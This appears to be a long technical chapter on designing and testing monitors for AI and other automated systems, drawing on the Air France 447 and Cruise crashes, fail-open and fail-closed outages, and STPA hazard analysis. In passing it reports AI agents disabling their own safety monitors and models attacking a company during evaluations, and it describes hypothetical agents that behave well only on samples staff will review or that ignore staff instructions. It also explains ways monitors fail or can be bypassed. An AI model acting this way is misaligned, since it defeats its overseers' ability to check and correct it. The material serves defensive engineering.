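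Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the accident would otherwise have added about deploying these models.

The reviewer mainly objects that the tests could have missed a small but important effect. Two graders with different instructions might disagree on 3% of samples, and that much noise could hide a 1% change caused by the reasoning. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the monitorability score would not change.

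In this scenario, the pressure would affect 1.5% × 0.1% of all samples, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Even this small share could matter, because training a leading model involves an enormous number of tokens. If the total were ten trillion, which is the reviewer's guess because OpenAI doesn't publish the figure, the pressure would affect 150 million tokens. OpenAI's experiments are good evidence about the properties they measured, but rare statements about a model's goals may respond to training at a different rate.

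The reviewer puts the probability that the accident suppressed such statements at about 3%. Even if it did, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, because the model would have to plan it. The suppression would mainly hide evidence about the model's goals. Developers might miss a warning, and the habit could spread to later models that learn from this one's outputs.

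Redwood Research proposes that OpenAI reduce the uncertainty by publishing how much the scores changed when graders saw the reasoning, relative to the normal variation in scores. It also proposes that OpenAI repeat its experiments with rare statements about misaligned goals. For now, the reassuring conclusion partly depends on trusting OpenAI, which added information to its account at the reviewer's request but did not share all its evidence.

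Anthropic has made the same mistake as OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic took a long time to notice it. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end of training.

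An automated scan is a sensible response to mistakes that people repeatedly overlook, but it covers only direct grading of a model's reasoning. Training on answers alone can also change how a model reasons, and a new model may copy unclear reasoning from an older one. The reviewer thinks either effect may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. A company therefore has to keep measuring monitorability even if no grader sees the reasoning.

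### What the monitor's own records leave out

Developers who want to improve a monitor may start with its past decisions, but these records are incomplete because nobody saw what the blocked actions would have done, and hazardous cases that the monitor missed may never have been labeled as hazardous. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which cases get a label.

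Zhang and colleagues showed that gaps in the data can weaken a filter. Their filter normally learned partly from practice runs in which a backup controller took over. When they replaced these with more runs by the ordinary policy, the share of safe runs in the task with the object on a line fell from 100% to an average of 84%, with large differences between training runs. They suspect that the filter then had to assess actions unlike those in its data.

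The problem can be harder to see when the monitor classifies cases. Suppose a company's software agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month, and a monitor blocks those that look fraudulent.

| | Requests | Blocked | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake receipts | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Hijacked accounts | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Honest requests | 9,800 | 200 | 9,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 9,700 |

The monitor blocks 100 of the 200 frauds, so its true coverage is 50%. If the company labels every blocked request as fraud and every paid one as honest, the monitor has 100% coverage and no false alarms when measured against those labels. A new monitor will score well on the same test only if it repeats the old one's errors.

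The company could have staff investigate the 300 blocked requests. They would find the 200 false alarms, but the 100 missed frauds would still be labeled "honest", so measured coverage would remain at 100%.

Retraining on these corrected labels could even make the monitor worse. Suppose 100 of the honest requests look just like the 100 from hijacked accounts. Half of these 200 requests are fraudulent, but only 10 (5%) are labeled as fraud, so the new monitor may learn to let the whole group through. If it does, it will block none of them next month, and the records will contain no labeled examples of this fraud. Complaints from the owners of hijacked accounts would provide some of the missing labels, but only after the company had paid the refunds.

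#### Reviewing a random sample

The remedy is to have people review a random sample of cases, whatever the monitor decided. Suppose the company reviews all 300 blocked requests and a random tenth of the 9,700 paid ones. At five minutes each, the extra 970 reviews take about 81 hours. On average they uncover 10 frauds, 1 with a fake receipt and 9 from hijacked accounts. Each stands for 10 paid requests, so the company estimates that it missed 100 frauds and that coverage is 100 / (100 + 100), or 50%.

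This estimate is rough because the sample contained only 10 frauds. The true number of missed frauds could easily be anywhere from 50 to 180, which would mean coverage of 67% to 36%. Even so, the company has learned that the apparent 100% coverage was badly wrong.

The sample can also correct the training data if the developers weight each case by

1 / probability of review

Reviewers check every blocked request, so each one counts once, and each sampled paid request counts ten times. The hijacked accounts then contribute 10 + 9 × 10 = 100 frauds, which is the true number. The developers have to leave out the paid requests that nobody reviewed, because they don't know which were honest.

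The review has to be independent of the monitor. Reviewers who see the monitor's verdict may agree with it, and a language model that helps them may make the same errors as the monitor. If the reviewers' method recognizes only half of the frauds from hijacked accounts, coverage will appear to be nearly two-thirds when it is half, and more reviews of the same kind won't correct this.

Random review works poorly for very rare hazards. Suppose a monitor watches a million cases and detects 95 of the 100 harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 cases without alarms will probably contain none of the 5 it missed. The company could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the monitor missed fewer than about 300 harmful cases, so the company couldn't rule out a detection rate as low as 24%.

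The company can do better by sampling suspicious cases more often. It might review 10% of the cases that scored just below the alarm threshold and 0.1% of the others, weighting them by 10 and 1,000 respectively. Every case still needs some chance of selection, because otherwise reviewers would never see a kind of harm that the monitor scores as completely harmless.

Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted estimates of how often safety-relevant behavior occurs, using anonymized conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to GPT-5.2 Thinking. Unlike a collection of past alarms, such a sample can include problems that no monitor noticed. The estimates still depend on how accurate the conversation labels are.

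Reviewing cases that the monitor let through can't show what the blocked actions would have done. An investigator can often determine this for a refund, but not for a car that braked for a possible obstacle. Developers can replay the situation in a simulator with the intervention switched off, much as Terrosi and colleagues recorded each trip without the monitor before testing the monitor. For low-stakes actions, the company could also let a small random share of flagged cases proceed and observe the results. It might pay one in twenty flagged refunds under $20 and accept any losses in order to learn the monitor's real false-alarm rate.

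## Protection that fails in particular operating modes

An operating mode is a condition, such as manual driving, evaluation or recovery from a fault, that determines which rules and components are active. A company that lets flagged cases through to see what happens has also put its system into a different mode. A monitor that works well in one mode may be missing in another, receive bad information there, or trigger the wrong response, and tests in normal operation won't reveal these failures.

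A monitor's overall coverage is an average over the modes:

coverage = sum over all modes of (share of hazards in the mode × coverage in the mode)

Each operating mode is weighted by its share of hazards, not its share of time. Suppose a delivery robot spends 99% of its time driving normally and 1% recovering from faults such as a blocked camera. Its monitor averts 95% of hazards in normal driving but only 20% during recovery. If hazards were spread evenly over time, coverage would be about 94%. But recovery starts because something has gone wrong, so hazards are likely to be more frequent then. If 40% of them occur during recovery, coverage is only 65%.

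### A warning that stopped as the danger grew

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes how the aircraft's protections changed during its last minutes.

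In normal operation, the A330's flight control system limits the angle of attack, so the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the control system switched to alternate law, a mode without this limit. The pilots still had an audible stall warning.

But the warning also depended on airspeed. If all three measured speeds were below 60 knots (about 110 km/h), the system rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning could not sound. This rule prevented false alarms, because the sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle. However, a deep stall can itself cause the measured speeds to fall below 60 knots, which prevents the warning from sounding.

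| Situation | Measured speeds | Angle-of-attack readings | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cruise | Correct | Valid and low | Silent |
| Stall begins | Above 60 knots | Valid and too high | Sounds |
| Deep stall | Below 60 knots | Rejected | Silent |
| Nose lowered, still stalled | Above 60 knots again | Valid and too high | Sounds |

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds from 2:10:51 and stopped at about the time the captain returned from his rest. The angle of attack was then above 40 degrees, and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Shortly after 2:12, the copilot at the controls lowered the nose, as a pilot should in a stall. This made the speed readings valid, which restarted the warning. It restarted ten times before the crash, and at least twice the copilot apparently responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning but was the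 wrong action in a stall.

The ice had also already weakened the warning by causing falsely low speed readings. The warning triggers at a smaller angle of attack at high speed, because the aircraft stalls more easily. In the first seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the false readings probably raised the trigger to about 10 degrees, far above the actual angle. The warning sounded twice, for about a second or less each time, but should have lasted several seconds. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents tended to dismiss such warnings as false.

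An uninterrupted warning might not have saved the aircraft. The crew had not responded correctly to 54 seconds of continuous warning, and the investigators thought recovery was doubtless already impossible when the captain returned. But the interruptions made the situation harder for him to understand, and the investigators suggested that a stall warning that always works might help.

Designers could latch the warning so that once it starts, it continues until a valid reading shows that the danger has passed. Rejected readings would then leave the alarm on. The designers would need a separate signal to turn it off after landing, such as a sensor that detects weight on the wheels.

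### A recovery maneuver for the wrong kind of crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the root cause of the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timings in Exponent's analysis with those in a law firm's report.

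| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman enters the taxi's lane; braking now would avoid her, but the taxi speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
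| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a mode that gradually stops the car |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The taxi pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software selected between pulling over and staying in place based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The taxi pulled over because the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

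That choice relied on perception that had just failed. The system last classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, and the car's own body then hid much of her from its LiDAR. Her legs stayed in view of its cameras throughout the maneuver, but the software never identified them. A crash is likely to disturb the measurements that recovery software needs to choose its response.

The maneuver also offered little benefit. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the taxi had a location error and didn't detect that it was already in the lane next to the curb.

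Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the problem was something the design did not allow for. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before it moved again. The taxi waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over by then.

When the software can't tell a minor side impact from a collision that has left a person under the car, it is safer for the car to stay where it is. Moving the car can kill a person trapped under it. A stopped taxi can block traffic or an ambulance, and Cruise's cars had already caused such problems in San Francisco, but a short wait after a minor side impact would usually cause only some delay.

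One check, the wheel-slip monitor, did help. It could not recognize a person, but it detected that the car wasn't moving as commanded. Without it, the taxi might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. Simple physical checks like this can work even when the designers didn't foresee the particular danger.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. It reported that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary in this crash. The update is necessary, but it covers only one way of misjudging a collision. The recall report describes the danger as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground, but Koopman points out that remote staff, watching a delayed video, saw the woman on the taxi's hood before it ran over her. The software may therefore have misjudged a wider range of collisions than the report describes. A rule that the car stays put until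 it or a person confirms that nobody is underneath would depend less on classifying the crash correctly.

### Protection that someone has switched off

Engineers sometimes have a reason to disable the protection, as when Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. Evaluations of dangerous abilities often require disabling filters, because a filter that blocks the model's attempts would hide what the model can do. When OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, they were running without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI used in production.

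Such evaluations are brief, but they can produce many dangerous attempts because testers deliberately ask for dangerous behavior. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in 1 of 10,000 ordinary tasks and in 1 of 10 evaluation tasks. A million ordinary tasks would then produce 100 attempts, and so would 1,000 evaluation tasks. If a filter stops 95% of attempts in ordinary use but is off during the evaluation, 5 attempts go unblocked in ordinary use and 100 in the evaluation.

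Testers rarely need to turn off every safeguard. A filter that blocks attempts would spoil the measurement, but a monitor that only alerts staff can stay on. It may need different thresholds, because alarms for every attempt the testers asked for would make it hard to notice alarms about attempts to reach real systems.

The primary system may also remove its own protection. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had disabled or weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehavior, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

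### Handing over to a person or another model

A monitor often intervenes by handing the task to a fallback. The fallback may lack information about what went wrong, be less able to do the task, and operate with fewer checks. All three problems applied to the pilots of Air France Flight 447 when they took over after the autopilot disconnected.

The flight computers had detected a sudden drop in several measured speeds, but no message identified the speed readings as the cause. The screen showed only consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. One early message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to fear flying too fast. The pilots had practiced stalls in a simulator only at low altitude, where they expected the warning. They had no experience of flying by hand at high altitude, and they took over just as the automatic protection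 against stalling disappeared.

The guidance on the pilots' displays added to the confusion. The autopilot stayed off until someone pressed a button, but the flight director, a pair of bars that shows the pilot how to steer, disappeared and reappeared on its own. It sometimes returned in a different mode and showed a command to raise the nose. The BEA suggests that the bars' reappearance made them more credible and may have led the copilot to distrust the stall warning.

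#### Classifier-triggered fallback in 2026

Language models can now hand over to each other in a similar way, as when Opus 5 answers a biology request that a classifier has blocked for Anthropic's Fable 5. The service reruns the request, so the second model should receive the same text. But an application may keep some information outside the request. If an agent has just sent a payment and its software hasn't yet added the confirmation to the conversation, the second model may send the payment again.

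Opus 5's weakness in biology is useful when a request is dangerous. After a false alarm, a harmless user gets weaker answers, and the switch to Opus 5 usually lasts about an hour.

Suppose a classifier raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless requests, and a user sends 30 requests in an hour. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one switch is

1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.14

On average, the second model then answers about 7% of all requests, or 15 times the false-alarm rate. If false alarms cluster on certain subjects, fewer conversations will switch, but someone who works on one of those subjects may get the second model most of the time. A developer who counts only the classifier's refusals will miss most of this loss.

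When a conversation is handed from one model to another, guard models and probes that worked well with the first may not work with the second. Developers therefore have to test the second model with the checks that will run beside it, using conversations that switch models partway through.

Anthropic's handover fails closed, because the original refusal stands if the second model is overloaded. A sudden rise in false alarms could overload that model and turn many of those alarms into refusals.

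### When the monitor is down

An outage is also an operating mode, and protection during one depends on whether the system fails open or closed. A system that can take several kinds of action can fail open for some and closed for others.

Suppose a company's agents make 100 tool calls a minute, of which 90 read data and 10 change it. The monitor that approves these calls is down for 0.1% of the month, or 43 minutes. The table compares three rules for an outage of that length. It assumes that blocked calls wait until the monitor is running again, and that the monitor can then check 120 calls a minute, enough for the 100 new calls and 20 from the backlog.

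| Rule during the outage | Calls that run unchecked | Calls that wait | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 4,300 | 0 | None |
| Fail closed | 0 | 4,300 | 3.6 hours |
| Fail open for reading, closed for changes | 3,870 | 430 | 22 minutes |

The mixed rule prevents unchecked changes and lets most of the work continue. But reading can be harmful if an agent opens confidential files or a web page with hidden instructions, so the company might block those calls too. Calls that have waited a long time may be out of date, so the monitor has to check them against current conditions.

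The choice between failing open and failing closed should depend on how much harm one unchecked call could do. A wrong answer about opening hours is easy to correct, but a deleted database may not be. Failing closed seems excessive when a 43-minute fault causes hours of delay, and a company may be tempted to fail open everywhere, even for calls that could do lasting harm.

Monitor outages can also have the same cause as the hazard. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop and sends 5,000 calls a minute to a monitor that can check 120. If the monitor times out and fails open, the faulty agent has disabled its own protection and that of every other agent that shares the monitor. Limiting each agent's call rate before the calls reach the monitor would contain the problem.

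A monitor that only alerts people fails open unless its designers add another safeguard. If it crashes, the agent keeps working and the staff receive no alarms, just as when nothing is wrong.

### Modes and protections in one table

A table can show where protection is missing. Suppose a company's chatbot answers customers and can issue refunds. Filters check its text, a separate program checks each refund, and a monitor alerts staff to unusual patterns. In the table, the developers list the chatbot's operating modes and record which of these protections are active in each.

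| Mode | Text filters | Refund check | Alerts to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | On | On | On |
| After a switch to the fallback model | On | **Missing** | On |
| Text filter outage | Missing | On | On |
| Staff testing | Off | Off | Off |
| First five minutes after a restart | On | On | Missing |

The gap is in the second row. The developers built the refund check into the software that connects the first model to the payment system, but they connected the fallback model separately. If a customer's harmless question about medicines triggers a false alarm, that customer may then receive refunds that no program checks. The text filter, the refund check and the fallback model could still each pass their own tests. Moving the check into the payment system would close the gap, because the check would then run no matter which model requested the refund.

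Modes can also overlap. If a conversation stays with the fallback model for an hour, a filter outage may begin in that time. The conversation then has no text filters or refund check, only the alerts. If the alert monitor has also just restarted, the conversation has no protection. The developers therefore have to examine combinations of rows as well as single rows.

An empty cell isn't always a fault. For example, staff testing may be safe without any of these protections if the chatbot can reach only a dummy payment account. The table should state that condition, because unprotected testing becomes dangerous as soon as a tester connects the real account.

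### Keeping protection in place

One remedy for silent outages is a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. A separate program stops the agent when the signals no longer arrive. Suppose the monitor sends a signal every 10 seconds and the program acts after three in a row are missing. If stopping the agent takes 5 seconds, it runs unmonitored for at most about 35 seconds.

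Acting after one missing signal would be faster but would cause many needless stops. If the network loses 1% of signals at random, this rule would stop the agent about 86 times a day, while three losses in a row would occur about once every four months. Real network faults tend to last longer than one signal, so needless stops after three losses would be more common than this estimate.

A heartbeat signal can show that a monitor is running even when it isn't doing its job. The stall warning on Flight 447 was still running when it went silent, because the system had rejected its readings. A better heartbeat includes a test case that should trigger an alarm, such as a fake request to delete a database, and counts the monitor as working only if the alarm arrives. The monitor should also have a separate output for "can't tell", so that missing data isn't mistaken for safety.

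The system can also block an agent from working without a live monitor. An agent needs credentials, such as passwords or access keys, to reach a company's files and tools. The service that issues them could first send the monitor a test case, then issue credentials that expire after five minutes and renew them only while the monitor keeps passing such tests. An agent started without a monitor would have no access, and an agent whose monitor broke would lose access within minutes. The software still has to wait for approval before each action that could do serious harm in those minutes.

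These measures work only if the primary system can't change them. A coding agent that can edit every file in a project can also edit the monitor's settings if they are stored there, perhaps while it is trying to fix something else. The settings should be stored where the agent has no permission to write, and the monitor should run under a different account. The program that stops the agent needs the same separation. Telling the agent to leave the monitor alone is weaker protection, because it depends on the agent understanding and following the instruction.

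People still need a way to switch a monitor off, for example when it fails closed and blocks an urgent repair. The company can require a second person to approve this and have the monitor switch back on automatically after an hour. Without the automatic restart, a monitor that an engineer switched off for one repair may still be off weeks later, when the system is back in normal use.

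## Finding coupled failures by hazard analysis

A table of modes and protections can show that a check is missing. It is less useful for finding a check that is switched on but receives the wrong information or acts at the wrong moment. Engineers look for these faults with hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. They can start before the system is built.

### Why analyzing each component is not enough

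The traditional approach is to divide a system into components, study how each could fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain that this works only under four conditions:

- Each component operates independently.
- Components behave the same way alone as they do in the system.
- There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
- Analysts can study the interactions two at a time and combine the results.

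Analyzing a system's components separately assumes that they fail independently, behave the same alone as they do together, form no feedback loops, and interact in ways that can be studied in pairs. A monitored AI system can violate all four assumptions. A monitor may fail in the same cases as the primary system, and a guard model may judge pieces of text differently from complete answers. A safety filter forms a feedback loop with the controller. Three safety filters on a robot that moves in two dimensions may be compatible in every pair even though no command satisfies all three.

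Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The lander's software was meant to shut off the engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software wasn't supposed to be running then, but its developers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. By their account, the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface. No part had broken, so a list of broken parts would not have included the cause.

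### STPA, step by step

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents of this kind. Analysts using it describe a system as a set of controllers, which may be people or programs. Each controller receives feedback and chooses its commands using a model of the current situation. Thomas (2024) describes the lander's crash in these terms. The touchdown signal made the computer's model wrong, and the computer then gave a command that would have been correct on the ground.

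Suppose a company uses a software agent to maintain its customer database. A guard model reads each command the agent proposes and can stop the agent. A stop blocks all further commands until the engineer on duty lifts it.

#### Losses and hazards

The analysts first list the losses, which are outcomes the company can't accept. In this case, they are the permanent loss of customer records and a long interruption of service.

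They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. One hazard is that the agent deletes records that have no working copy. Another is that the database stays half changed. A disk fault is one of the bad conditions the system has to survive, not a hazard, because the company can't control when disks fail.

#### Who controls and informs whom

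Next, the analysts draw the controllers in order of authority, with arrows down for commands and up for feedback. The table contains the same information as the diagram.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Guard model | Sets its rules, lifts stops | Alerts |
| Engineer | Agent | Assigns tasks | Task reports |
| Guard model | Agent | Stops it | Proposed commands |
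| Agent | Database | Reads, changes and deletes records | Results of each command |

The guard model receives no feedback from the database, so it can read a command to delete old records but can't check whether a copy exists. A more accurate guard model would still lack this feedback.

#### Unsafe control actions

The analysts then ask when each command would be unsafe. Thomas (2013) lists four ways this can happen: a controller doesn't give a command that safety requires, gives one that causes harm, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or applies it too long. Later descriptions of STPA add commands given out of order. The table applies the four ways to the guard model's stop command, with one scenario and one requirement for each.

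| The stop is unsafe because | Scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The guard model doesn't give it | The agent runs a script that deletes records without a copy, and the guard model receives only the script's name | The guard model receives the full text of every script before it runs |
| The guard model gives it when it is harmful | The agent has deleted an old price list, and the guard model stops it before it loads the new one | After a stop at any step of a change, the database returns to its earlier state within 10 seconds |
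| It comes too late | The guard model needs 3 seconds at busy times, but the database waits only 2 seconds before it carries out a command | The database deletes nothing until it receives approval for that exact command |
| It ends too soon | The company's servers automatically restart the agent, and the new copy has no record of the stop | A stop survives every restart until the engineer lifts it |

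Engineers can check each requirement with a simple test. They can put a delete command inside a script, interrupt a price update after each step and compare the database with an earlier copy, delay the guard model's approval by a minute, and restart every component while a stop is in force. Some of these tests deliberately cause a fault, a method called fault injection.

The requirements can also conflict. If the guard model fails after it has approved the deletion of the old price list, the agent may have to wait for approval to load the new one, leaving customers without prices even though nobody has stopped the agent. The requirement to restore the database therefore has to cover long waits as well as stops. Analysts have to repeat the analysis after adding requirements, because each requirement changes the system.

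#### Causal scenarios

A command can be unsafe for many reasons, and the table gives only one for each type. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe a method that looks for causes in four places around the control loop. For a deletion that the guard model should have prevented, it might produce these scenarios:

- **The decision:** The guard model receives the full command, but its rules treat the records as temporary files.
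- **The feedback:** The guard model receives only the name of a script.
- **The path of the command:** The guard model sends a stop to a server that the agent has already left.
- **The response:** The agent stops, but a script that it started earlier keeps running.

Testing the guard model on labeled commands could reveal only the faulty rule, because in the other three scenarios the guard model may classify everything it receives correctly.

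### Applications to AI in 2025 and 2026

Hazard analysis is well established in other industries, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that its use on the most advanced AI systems was still comparatively limited. Two recent studies show what STPA can produce when applied to these systems.

#### An agent that monitors chats

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) uses STPA to list ways people could lose control of a system that contains an AI. It applies the list to an invented case in which an intelligence agency's AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb threats. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and can update the agent's instructions.

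The hazard was a threat that nobody identified. In one scenario, the agent can predict which chats the staff will sample and follows its instructions only in those, so the samples make it look better than it is. In another, the staff take so long to approve new search terms that the suspects have already changed their wording.

In a third scenario, the staff tell the agent always to flag a certain term. The agent ignores the instruction because following it would bury the reviewers in false alarms. The staff see only that the agent has disobeyed, and by forcing it to comply, they make a missed threat more likely.

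Barrett and colleagues report that their method was straightforward to apply. But they didn't test it on a real system or compare it with other methods, and they state that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. They also left out systems with several interacting agents and systems in which an AI is the controller. The guard model in the worked example is an AI controller, so their list would need additions before a company could use it for that model.

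#### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent that a hypothetical AI company uses internally. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and assumed that it already had monitoring, human code review and restricted environments for some agents.

Their STPA covered three controllers (the safety team, a software engineer and the agent) and seven commands. It produced eight hazards, several of which concern the monitor's relationship to the agent:

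- The agent works faster than the monitoring system can detect a problem and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate it.
- The safeguards don't match the agent's actual abilities.
- Important information reaches people only after automated components have filtered it.

For each hazard, the researchers wrote requirements for preventing it, correcting it and recovering from any loss. Not all of these are ready to test. One requires the time needed to detect and intervene to be shorter than the agent's speed of operation, which compares a time with a speed. A more practical follow-up requires the company to slow the agent or hold its outputs when oversight falls behind, until oversight catches up. An engineer could test this by delaying the monitor and checking whether any output gets through.

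The table also lists no command that is unsafe because it ends too soon or lasts too long. That is reasonable for a command that shuts the agent down at once, but a change to the agent's permissions stays in effect, so an engineer who restored access too soon could create a hazard that the table omits.

The researchers also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variation in everyday work can add up to an accident. With it, they found a possible way for an agent to influence its own evaluation without trying to. The agent writes code and tests, the company adds them to its shared code, and reviewers later use that code as their standard for what is normal. If the agent regularly makes the same mistake, the tests may come to accept it.

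The FRAM analysis also identified the danger of replacing a model while keeping a monitor calibrated to the old one. The driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues and Duan's tests of activation probes provide independent evidence of it. The other patterns lack such evidence here. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the researchers relied only on published descriptions.

A third method, applied to published safety policies, found gaps in authority. For instance, the policies named an officer who could allow a model's early internal use before a full audit, but no one who could restrict that use. Carlucci and colleagues point out that someone may hold this power without being named in public documents.

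#### How far the researchers validated the results

Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of these hazards occur in practice. They didn't rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because the necessary data aren't public. They expect other analysts would draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

The OpenAI coding agents that disabled or weakened their own monitoring are a real example of AI systems influencing the tools used to check them. But the public documents behind the study already described agents that could try to modify their safeguards, so the example doesn't show that STPA can predict unknown dangers.

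A language model also wrote about 250 detailed scenarios for the study, and a second instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types. The researchers reviewed the output but warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered. If the model writing the scenarios has the same blind spots as the agent or its guard model, it may omit the cases that both would get wrong.

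*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses language models for hazard analysis. The hazards it lists include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors. A company that relies on such software therefore needs to keep records of what the model received and have people write some scenarios before they see the model's list.

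### Three other methods

#### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component can fail and work out the effects. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to set priorities.

Suppose a crash of the guard model scores 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 54. Another fault, in which the guard model attaches its approval to the wrong command, might score 9, 2 and 8, which multiply to 144. The company would work on the second fault first, although it is rarer, because staff are less likely to notice it.

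FMEA is good at finding crashes, lost connections and filters that fail open. It is weaker at finding failures that occur when every component works as intended. A careful analyst might still list "receives incomplete text" as a failure of the guard model, so the result depends partly on how broadly the analyst defines failure.

#### Dependent failure analysis

Automotive engineers use dependent failure analysis to check whether two components are as independent as the design assumes. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading failures, in which a fault in one component disables the other. Analysts examine what the components share, such as power, sensors, software and communication links.

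Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft fault that hazard analysis should find. If a battery malfunctioned, a control system was supposed to open valves to remove smoke. But the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the control system, so the valves couldn't move. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

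For a guard model and an agent, the analysts would look for a shared base model, a shared safety policy or a server that both can overload. If their checklist was written for electronics, they would have to add shared training data to it. The analysis can identify reasons for the two components to fail together, but it doesn't measure the covariance of their failures. It may also miss a stop command that arrives too late, because independent components can still act in the wrong order.

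#### Contracts between components

A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Two components fit together if

sender's guarantee ⇒ receiver's assumption

which means that any output the sender is allowed to produce is one the receiver can handle. In the bleach example, the streaming software guaranteed pieces of 30 words, while the company had tested the filter only on complete answers. If the filter's contract had stated that assumption, an engineer could have found the mismatch without running either component.

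Software can also check a contract during operation. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a monitor that does this for a neural network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The contract required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 meters with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times without warning. The monitor caught 29 of those failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

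With so few cases, the monitor's true coverage could be from about 79% to 99%, and its false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. The test also seems partly circular, because Yang and Wang recorded failures by checking whether the network's output broke the same rule that the monitor checked.

In both missed failures, the network confidently labeled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the contract had no rule about wrong labels. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that compares the network's label with what the object really is. A simulator has that information but a car on the road doesn't, so the car's monitor would need another source, such as a second sensor.

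### Which method finds more?

The table gives rough judgments of whether each method would find each of four faults in a guard model. The judgments are based on how the methods work, not on measurements.

| Fault | FMEA | Dependent failure analysis | Contracts | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It crashes and lets every command through | Likely | Unlikely | Possibly | Likely |
| It makes the same mistakes as the agent | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Possibly |
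| It receives text in pieces | Possibly | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Its stop interrupts a half-finished change | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Likely |

STPA covers the widest range, but its diagram shows commands and feedback, not the training data that the agent and the guard model share, so analysts may overlook this link. A company that uses STPA still has reason to add a dependent failure analysis.

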